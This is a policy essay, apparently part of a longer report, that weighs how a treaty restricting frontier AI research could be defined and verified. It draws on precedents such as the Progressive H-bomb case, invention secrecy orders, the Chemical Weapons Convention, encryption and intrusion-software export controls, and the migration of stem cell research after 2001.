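American law treats some knowledge as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, "Restricted Data" means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and about producing special nuclear material or using it for energy, except what the government has released. The lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that the government does not have to show that an official classified the information or that anybody leaked it. Under Article VIII,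 by contrast, research is presumed free unless it meets the test. The nuclear rule has a clearer boundary, but an equivalent for AI would make every paper on training a model secret until an official released it.

A court considered the nuclear rule in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the information was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren temporarily forbade publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would infringe the freedom of the press, an error people could later correct, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear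 war, which nobody could undo. The argument for restricting AI research relies on the same "disparity of risk".

The injunction did not keep the information secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, other newspapers published it, the government gave up, and the article appeared that November. By then, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, officials had reclassified reports that an investigator found in a public library at the Los Alamos laboratory, closed the library, and classified a letter from physicists to a senator, which seven newspapers then printed. Because the government dropped the case, the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. An injunction works poorly once outsiders can work out an idea for themselves, and far more people can train a language model than could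 design a hydrogen bomb in 1979.

Patent law offers a longer-lived precedent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office sends applications that may affect national security to the relevant agencies. If an agency objects to disclosure, a secrecy order bars the inventor from revealing the invention, on penalty of a fine or prison. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the Patent Office's figures, reports 6,471 orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year and lifted 40.

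Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, criticises how little inventors can find out in advance. The list of sensitive topics is classified, and the 1971 version, which the government later released, included inflatable boats and solar generators. Inventors can claim compensation, but a 1980 congressional report called that right "more illusory than real". She argues that the orders may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, though inventors have rarely challenged them in court.

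The system has survived partly because it seldom affects outsiders. Private inventors received about 15 new orders a year between 2020 and 2024, and nearly all the others went to the government's own inventors and contractors. Frontier AI research, by contrast, takes place mostly in private companies. Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the secrecy orders were meant to end the research they covered. The United States kept designing hydrogen bombs in secret, whereas the draft treaty would require governments to stop their own AI research too.

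Biologists once stopped some of their own experiments. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The following year, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on voluntary guidelines. These ruled out a few especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA that contains toxin genes or comes from highly pathogenic organisms, and let most other work resume with safety precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, issued rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared hazards did not appear.

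That pause was easy to sustain because it lasted only months, most of the researchers depended on public grants, and there was hardly any industry to lose money. The biologists could also name the experiments they wanted to avoid, such as cloning a toxin gene, so a laboratory knew whether it was about to do one. AI researchers often cannot know whether a project will "materially advance" AI.

### Checking that research has stopped

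*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 mechanisms governments could use to verify such a ban, but does not settle which research to forbid. Scher is also the first author of the draft treaty.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations | Small projects leave few physical traces |
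| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance registration of research plans | Inspectors must already know the organisation |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, monitoring what models are working on | Chips that nobody has found escape |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and models that can do AI research from spreading | Gives no direct evidence of a violation |

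The list contains candidate methods, some of which Scher expects to prove unworkable or undesirable. It includes polygraphs, although scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. He has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding secret projects. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. For known companies, he favours software that would protect trade secrets by reading all their code and alerting a human inspector only when something looks suspicious. Inspectors would still have to check that the software received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

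Research is harder to detect than large training runs because much of it needs little equipment. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations behind the leading open models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing used in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more than 8 H100s, half the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. The inventors of the transformer used eight older chips that together had roughly a tenth of the capacity of one H100. The experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, which an unmonitored cluster at the treaty's limit could repeat in under an hour.

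Barnett's figures understate the work involved because they cover published successes and omit earlier failed experiments. Many of the papers also did not test their idea in a large model, and Scher reports that ideas which do well in small experiments often fail in larger ones. A secret team might therefore find twenty promising methods and not know which work at the frontier. To find out, it would need more chips, which would be easier to detect, or time on a monitored cluster, where inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method in the code. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop published innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, limits on computing will hinder research more in 2028 than they would have in the past. Barnett still concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

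Inspectors could also track people. The paper proposing the draft treaty estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable figure for the number of researchers who matter. That is few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when a group leaves for unexplained jobs.

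He guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the total effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it would depend on whether people expected to be caught. If progress slowed in proportion, what now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. But the people who continued would differ from those who stopped, and some might work for a government that had decided to cheat and could give them chips, money and protection from prosecution.

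### Free expression and safety research

In the United States, the draft's ban on publishing prohibited research would conflict with the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override. American courts presume that an order against publication is unconstitutional. Judge Robert Warren made an exception in 1979 for a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb because he expected "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", and he compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime. A paper describing how to make training 12% more efficient would probably not meet that test, since any catastrophe would depend on many later decisions by other people.

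Warren also thought that citizens could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build the bomb. This is less true of AI, because outside researchers need technical detail to judge a company's safety claims, and the public would need some of it to judge whether a research ban was still necessary. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting publication and funding. Governments can refuse grants without censoring anyone, but this would have little effect on companies that fund their own research.

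The fear of prosecution that Scher counts on would also deter some lawful work. A scientist whose interpretability project might reveal a better training method has reason to change fields, and universities have reason not to employ her. Registering plans in advance would help, because researchers could get a ruling before they started, but the ruling would not protect them if the work produced an unexpected result. The vaguer the boundary, the more safety research the ban would discourage. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse the mechanisms to suppress legitimate research or persecute political opponents. A state that interviews scientists and monitors their computers to enforce the treaty can also learn a good deal about them that is unrelated to AI.

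People who believe that the next few advances could cause human extinction may accept all these harms, as Warren accepted the harm to the press. But his order covered one article with potentially dangerous technical details, whereas the draft would restrict a whole field, including work whose contribution to any danger nobody can estimate.

### When AI systems do the research

The methods for tracking researchers are based on the assumption that progress depends on scarce human experts. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, possibly all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. It would have few employees who could become whistleblowers, and governments would learn little by tracking where scientists work.

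Automation does make some monitoring less objectionable, because inspectors could have software read everything a model writes without invading a scientist's privacy. But users or models could disguise forbidden work, and since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, inspectors would have to find nearly every relevant cluster. A treaty could instead try to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score poorly on tests of AI research. Such a rule would also prevent better programming assistants, and no current test can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

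Whether automated research would defeat a limit on compute depends again on how much algorithms need scale. In the usual model, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out, capability C is the quality of the algorithms A multiplied by the training compute T:

C = A × T

Automated researchers could then raise capability indefinitely on the same chips by improving A. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T, so capability cannot rise above T² until the developer obtains more compute. In that case, a limit on chips would cap capability no matter how many automated researchers were working. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reality is partway towards the extreme case, but they are too small to show how far.

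## Treaties and export rules for chemicals and software

Governments have for decades regulated toxic chemicals and software that protects computers or breaks into them. Like AI, both are useful to almost everyone but dangerous in some hands. The treaty on chemicals has lasted almost thirty years despite serious violations. Governments later loosened the software controls, which had restricted many people they were not meant to stop.

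### What the chemical treaty forbids

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its drafters had to deal with chemicals such as phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War but which manufacturers now use to make plastics, so banning it would have shut down part of the chemical industry. The drafters also had to account for new weapons, since banning only a list of known ones would have encouraged chemists to invent others.

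Article II avoids both problems by covering every toxic chemical and then exempting legitimate purposes, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. In the text published by the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided that the types and quantities fit those purposes. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The Convention permits peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine. The other permitted purposes are protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

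The condition about types and quantities makes the criterion much easier to enforce than a plain purpose clause. A university may keep a few milligrams of the nerve agent sarin to test an antidote. A government with five tonnes cannot give the same explanation, because no antidote research needs that much. Inspectors can weigh the stock without having to prove intent. A similar condition for AI would apply to a company that says it is training a model to find tumours but has reserved enough chips for 10²⁶ operations.

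The list of permitted purposes has caused disputes. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and about 130 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, one of the permitted purposes. That December, Pearson (2002) reported in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference* concern among experts that work on "non-lethal" chemical weapons could seriously erode the treaty. The members decided only in 2021, by a divided vote, that law enforcement does not justify spraying chemicals of this kind.

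### How inspectors use the three lists

The criterion covers far more chemicals than inspectors could check, so the treaty has three lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that members must report.

| Schedule | Examples | Peaceful use | What members declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Almost none | Nearly all production; a state may hold one tonne at most |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | Limited | Sites that handle more than a set amount, between 1 kg and 1 tonne a year |
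| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale industry | Sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year |

The system works in four steps.

1. Each state makes the treaty's prohibitions a crime under its own law and collects figures from its chemical companies.
2. It declares the relevant sites and quantities to the OPCW every year.
3. Inspectors visit some of the declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate and complete. The OPCW describes these routine visits as cooperative, and its inspectors do not act as investigators. They also visit large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these could switch to making weapons.
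4. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any place in that country, declared or not. The suspected state may not refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. According to Pearson, practice runs had revealed significant logistical problems by 2002. An accuser also risks finding nothing and facing an inspection in return. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before letting them into the site. That delay is tolerable for chemicals because nerve agents leave traces in pipes and soil. It would be too long for an AI treaty, since someone can copy a model's weights to another country and delete the original within hours.

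The broad ban and the short lists each make up for a weakness in the other. The lists spare inspectors from judging the purpose of every chemical plant in the world. The ban still applies if a weapons chemist alters a molecule so that it is no longer on a list. The lists also keep a company's other products secret, because inspectors can set their analysing equipment to report only matches with a library of relevant chemicals.

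An AI treaty could use the same structure as the chemical treaty, with a general ban on dangerous systems and a compute threshold above which developers must declare their training runs. MIRI's draft treaty resembles this, but it bans any training run above its upper compute limit. By contrast, a company that makes 31 tonnes of phosgene only has to report it under the chemical treaty, so the treaty's list can include ordinary industrial chemicals without doing much harm to industry.

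The purpose criterion itself transfers less well to AI. Like the purpose clauses in explosives law, it does not cover unintended danger. A company that sincerely wanted to use AI to cure diseases would have a permitted purpose, even if its system later caused an accident.

### Stockpiles, Syria and Novichok

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. By then the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles worldwide, a total of 72,304 tonnes. This came eleven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline, but no other treaty has eliminated an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction under inspection.

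Syria shows what can happen when a declaration is false. It had not joined the treaty by August 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed many hundreds of people. Under threat of American air strikes, it joined within weeks and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Attacks continued, including one with sarin that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. OPCW investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible for several other attacks with sarin or chlorine. Russia had used its UN Security Council veto to end an earlier joint investigation. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this had little effect on a government fighting for its survival.

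The Novichok nerve agents tested the definition more directly. Soviet chemists had developed them in secret, and the negotiators left them off the schedules. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, attackers used a Novichok in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. He survived, but months later a woman came into contact with the poison and died. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility.

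The poison was already illegal. Sixteen years earlier, Pearson had argued that the treaty had no gap for Novichoks, because the criterion covers all toxic chemicals and the schedules were never meant to be complete. But no schedule listed Novichoks, so nobody had to declare them and routine inspectors did not look for them. In November 2019 the members changed the schedules for the first time, adding several families of nerve agents, including Novichoks. The changes took effect in June 2020. That August somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the criterion covered but the schedules still did not list.

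The governments involved denied having the weapons or using them, and powerful allies protected those that were caught. No government argued that sarin was a pesticide or that a Novichok fell outside the treaty, so none of these failures came from a vague definition. Measured against the five steps that any rule on AI development has to get through, the chemical treaty is strong on definition and weaker on detection and penalties.

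### Encryption as a munition

Until 1996 American export rules classed strong encryption as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. Exporting it required a licence from the State Department, largely because American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

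This threshold aged badly. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 9 × 10¹⁰ keys a second. At that speed:

- A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², possibilities, which take 12 seconds to try.
- A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possibilities, which take about nine days.
- A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possibilities, which take more than 10²⁰ years.

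Software that was easy to export gave foreign customers hardly any protection. Some American companies sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad.

Officials also had trouble defining what they were controlling. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook with program code printed in it, and the department said he could. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department said the disk was a munition. The publisher of Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program, later used this distinction to export the program's code legally in printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages and reassembled the program.

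Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled that source code can be protected speech and that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The full court withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeal court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question, so it is still uncertain how American judges would treat a ban on publishing AI training code.

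Foreign competition probably did more than the courts to end the policy. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies were losing sales to these products, and foreign buyers could get strong encryption anyway. The government had moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules in 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products of any key length to most of the world after a technical review, and lifted nearly all restrictions on publicly available source code.

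The controls did cause some delay, since for years millions of people used the weak encryption that came with their software. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found they could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which put Americans at risk as well.

Strong encryption was easy to make abroad because the methods were public and a competent programmer could write the software on an ordinary computer. Many ideas for training AI more efficiently are also easy to use abroad, as are open weights that somebody has already downloaded. Training a frontier model abroad is not easy, because a foreign competitor needs thousands of advanced chips as well as the method.

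### The control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods that should need an export licence. Its members include the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union, but not China. They decide by consensus. Their decisions are not legally binding, and each member applies the lists through its own law.

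*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts how the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France responded by proposing a control on "intrusion software", which the Wassenaar group adopted in 2013. The definition covers software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracts or changes data, or alters a program's "standard execution path" so that the program follows instructions from outside.

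The members knew that this definition was broad, and they did not require a licence for intrusion software itself. Instead, one entry controlled systems and programs made specifically to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and another controlled technology for developing it. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* defended this approach because it targeted the tools used to create, deliver and direct malicious software rather than the code that infects a device.

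Security researchers use much the same tools. Companies hire testers to break into their networks and find the weak points before criminals do. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. Her notes on how the program works could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) set out the American plan for applying the control. The control would cover network-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", and exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada. By default, officials would refuse to license anything that could exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about. Under this plan, a researcher in Texas who found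 a flaw in a German company's router could have needed a licence to explain it privately to that company, but not to publish the explanation, because American export rules do not apply to published information. The rule would thus have discouraged researchers from telling the manufacturer first, which is safer.

The proposal drew 264 comments, and the Commerce Department withdrew it after security companies, researchers and the EFF objected. The United States then tried to change the international text, but any change needed the consent of every member. It failed to get narrower language in December 2016 and succeeded a year later.

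| | Wording of 2013 | Amended wording |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and software | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For its "generation, command and control, or delivery" |
| Software updates | No exception | Exempt if the system's owner or administrator authorises them |
| Technology | All technology for developing intrusion software | The same, except for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |

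Hinck dates all three changes to December 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016* already contains the phrase "command and control". The exemptions in the other two rows first appear in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists*. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who took part in the talks, thought the exemptions were important because researchers could now share information about flaws across borders without a licence, according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017).

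The amendment left the definition of intrusion software as broad as before. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote further exceptions when it applied the control, more than eight years after the original agreement. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains them in 34 questions and answers. Exporters can send the tools without a licence to most private customers in friendly countries, but not to many foreign governments. This exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission.

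The 2013 software rule defined a dangerous tool by its technical functions. This failed because attackers and defenders need the same functions, so the 2017 revision added tests of purpose and recipient. The chemical treaty had included its permitted purposes from the start. MIRI's draft treaty exempts research on specific applications but not safety research, so it could have the same problem as the 2013 rule. An exemption for named safety activities, such as reporting a dangerous behaviour to the developer, would be fairly similar to the 2017 revision. It would work less well for interpretability research whose results also make training cheaper, whereas disclosing a software flaw at least helps the manufacturer remove it.

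Another control from 2013, narrower from the outset, covers systems that monitor internet traffic only if they work on a network of national scale, extract and index the content of messages, search for particular people and map their relationships. A product that lacks any one of these functions is exempt, as is one designed for marketing. This kind of definition covers few harmless products, but a manufacturer can avoid it by selling the functions separately. The American proposal of 2015 was meant to prevent this by also covering equipment that the exporter intended to be combined into such a system.

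### Why some technologies are harder to control

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe theorize that two dimensions explain why states can agree to limit some dual-use technologies and not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the two uses look alike, states need closer inspection to detect cheating.

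Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used in both, inspectors who examine it may also learn about many of a country's other military and civilian activities, so states are reluctant to let them in. Inspectors who visit a nuclear plant, by contrast, learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Agreements are easiest to reach when military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart and the technology has few uses. They are hardest to reach in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where the two versions look alike and the technology is widely used. States then need intrusive inspections but find them too risky to accept. When only one of these problems is severe, either similar versions or wide use, negotiators can usually work around it.

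Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases. By their own assessment, 23 cases strongly support it, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Rockets are a good example. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans demanded inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets flew from large, well-known launch centres. The two governments could tell them apart from a distance and agreed on limits without inspectors.

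Three rounds of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Spacecraft could by then approach and dock with each other, so a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused.

The claim about the dead zone rests on only five cases, and two of them are doubtful support. Vaynman and Volpe record no attempt at an agreement on motor vehicles, and for biology since 1953, states did agree on a ban, though without inspections. The theory also leaves out how much states want a weapon. Chemical weapons were easier for armies to give up because they are not very useful against troops with masks and protective suits.

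### How hard a case AI is

The classification of chemicals is Vaynman and Volpe's own, and they expected AI to fall into the dead zone. They left encryption and microprocessors out of their data because neither is a weapon on its own, but said that most of the technologies they excluded would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated. The table extends their method to encryption and separates AI chips from AI models.

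| Technology | Can observers tell military from civilian use? | Military integration | Civilian integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | Rarely without inspection | Low | High |
| Encryption | No | High | High |
| AI chips | No, but large clusters are visible | High and rising | High |
| AI models | No | High and rising | High |

States can agree to inspections of a technology with wide civilian use, as they did for chemicals. Chemical companies worried about their trade secrets, so negotiators limited the inspections. Armies had little to hide because only small specialised units handled chemical weapons. Armed forces are adopting AI more widely, for tasks from intelligence analysis to logistics. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse to reveal their algorithms because even limited information could expose other military systems. They conclude that efforts to control AI face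 "insurmountable challenges".

That conclusion concerns agreements on military AI, which would have to separate military uses from civilian ones. A limit on training compute would apply to hospitals, chatbot companies and armies alike, so inspectors would only have to establish the size of a training run. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a precedent, since it forbids all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, including those meant for digging canals. Few people missed that civilian use, but a low limit on AI training would give up valuable civilian products, so states would accept a larger economic loss in exchange for easier detection.

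Training a frontier model is also more like nuclear technology than the finished model is, because training is expensive and only a few organisations do it, at a limited number of sites. States accepted inspectors in their nuclear plants under similar conditions. A large data centre is more awkward to inspect, because the same building may serve banks, hospitals and the defence ministry, and its owner's training methods may be worth billions of dollars. Inspectors would need tools that measure how much computation a training run uses without revealing the code, much as the OPCW's analysing equipment can show listed chemicals and conceal the rest. Nobody has yet shown that such tools would work against a government determined to cheat.

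Chips are easier to count than models, but legal definitions of them also go out of date. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) controls "neural computers" but defines them as hardware that can itself adjust the connections between its components. On an ordinary reading, that excludes the chips behind today's models, which make those adjustments in software. The list also controls fast computers, but its measure of speed counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the kind used in scientific simulation. AI developers mostly train with 16 bits or fewer, so a chip that could handle only numbers that short would score zero, however good it was at training models. Since 2017, members have raised the limit for ordinary computers from 16 to 70 units on this measure, and the United States has written separate rules for AI chips.

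Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems justified for finished models. A developer can adapt a civilian model for military work with new instructions or a little more training, and an inspector could learn its purpose only by seeing how its owner uses it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that in such cases states regulate behaviour instead, for example by forbidding certain attacks, but admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. A treaty limiting large training runs is more promising, but only while dangerous systems still need large clusters.

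## Whether restricted research moves abroad

A limit on large training runs restricts a company only if the company cannot train elsewhere. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, predicted that AI companies would exploit differences between countries' laws, as the offshore finance industry does. In his example, a firm that wants to sway a foreign election sets up a holding company in Bermuda, licenses an algorithm from Ireland, leases a data centre in Brazil and collects its profits in Guernsey. He also pointed to shipowners who register their ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid strict safety and labour rules, even though ships are enormous and easy to track. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer rules.

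Both arguments rest on analogy, and neither includes a figure for how much research has moved. The shipping analogy is also flawed. A Panamanian flag helps a shipowner because maritime law ties many duties to the flag, so the owner can stay in Athens or Hamburg and the ship can keep sailing the same routes. But if a state regulates whoever operates a data centre on its territory, a company cannot avoid the rules by registering in Panama and keeping its chips where they are.

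### What a company can take with it

A company consists of several things that can move separately, at very different speeds.

| What moves | How fast | How visible | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Weeks to months | Public registers show it | Taxes and shareholders; the work itself may stay put |
| Staff | Months | Colleagues and the press notice large departures | Visas, families, pay |
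| Money | Hours to days | Banks keep records | Sanctions and frozen accounts |
| Chips | Months; longer if someone must build the data centre | Freight, buildings and power use are hard to hide | Electricity supply and export licences |
| Model weights | Minutes to hours | Almost invisible | The developer's security; the recipient needs chips to run them |
| Published ideas | At once | Anyone can read them, and nobody sees who applies them | The skill and computing power to apply them |

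A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second can send it abroad in under 11 minutes. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips fills 12,500 servers of about 130 kilograms each, or roughly 1,600 tonnes in total, not counting cables and cooling equipment. It needs more than 100 megawatts of power wherever it is installed.

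Companies rarely have to ship chips, however, because they can rent chips that are already abroad. The training run then moves while the staff, the legal seat and the money stay at home. A state that wants to know whether its rule is driving research away therefore has to track each of these, and most measurements from other fields cover only one or two.

### American stem cell research after 2001

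In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines (cultures that renew themselves) that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists obtain them by destroying embryos. Private and state money remained unrestricted, although a laboratory that also used federal money had to keep the federally funded work physically separate.

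*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated what would have happened without the policy. A count of American papers would not by itself show the policy's effect, because the field was three years old and biology research was spreading to new countries anyway.

1. They took 16 key papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list that the National Institutes of Health had published in June 2001. For each year they counted the later papers that cited these, and separated American papers from foreign ones.
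2. They did the same for key papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered it at about the same time, it seemed equally important, and the policy did not affect it.
3. They measured how much further American follow-up work had fallen behind foreign work in stem cells than in RNA interference.

By this measure, American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The August announcement can't explain much of the fall in 2001, because a paper takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and his co-authors link that fall to scientists' uncertainty after the presidential election about what the new government would fund.

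The 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but other institutions did not. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors dipped in 2001 but showed no effect after that, so some scientists apparently kept working by finding a partner in a more permissive country.

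*An international gap in human ES cell research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) identified 132 papers from November 1998 to the end of 2004 that used or created human embryonic stem cells. It found that foreign teams published significantly more of these papers than American teams after 2002. The American share fell from a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Yet American institutions kept entering the field, making up 11 of the 24 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 and 21 of the 50 that did so in 2004.

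Few US stem cell scientists seem to have emigrated. Aaron Levine surveyed 378 stem cell researchers and 1,029 other medical researchers for *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), according to Capitol Weekly. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) reports his main results. Heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times more likely than heads of other laboratories to have received a job offer from abroad in the past year. About 34% of all offers to stem cell scientists were for posts in California, compared with 11% in other fields. These figures don't show how many scientists accepted the offers, and BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* quotes the study's warning that the foreign offers were too few for firm conclusions. The addresses in scientists' papers show a brief rise in moves abroad in 2003, but it was too small to distinguish from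 chance. More of them moved to California after its voters approved $3 billion for the research in November 2004.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. American scientists wrote or co-wrote 34% of them, the same as their share in RNA interference. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because most of the papers appeared late in the decade, after states and donors had replaced the federal money, so a deep early drop hardly affects the total. The funding limit delayed the research by a few years and moved much of it to California and Massachusetts.

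Outright legal restrictions had a larger effect. Vakili and colleagues looked at ten countries with constrained policies, including Germany, Italy and Japan, most of which had made some human embryonic stem cell research illegal. Those countries produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. The 34 countries with flexible policies produced 37% and 54%, respectively. These shares don't establish that research moved from the first group to the second. They add up to 100%, so if German scientists had stopped and nobody had taken over their work, the other countries' shares would still have risen.

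There is better evidence of leakage in the creation of new cell lines, the work that the American policy targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that Americans doing this work tended to choose partners in more permissive countries than other stem cell researchers did. The difference narrowed after 2005, when conditions at home improved. The subfield is small, and the comparison included only 37 American papers.

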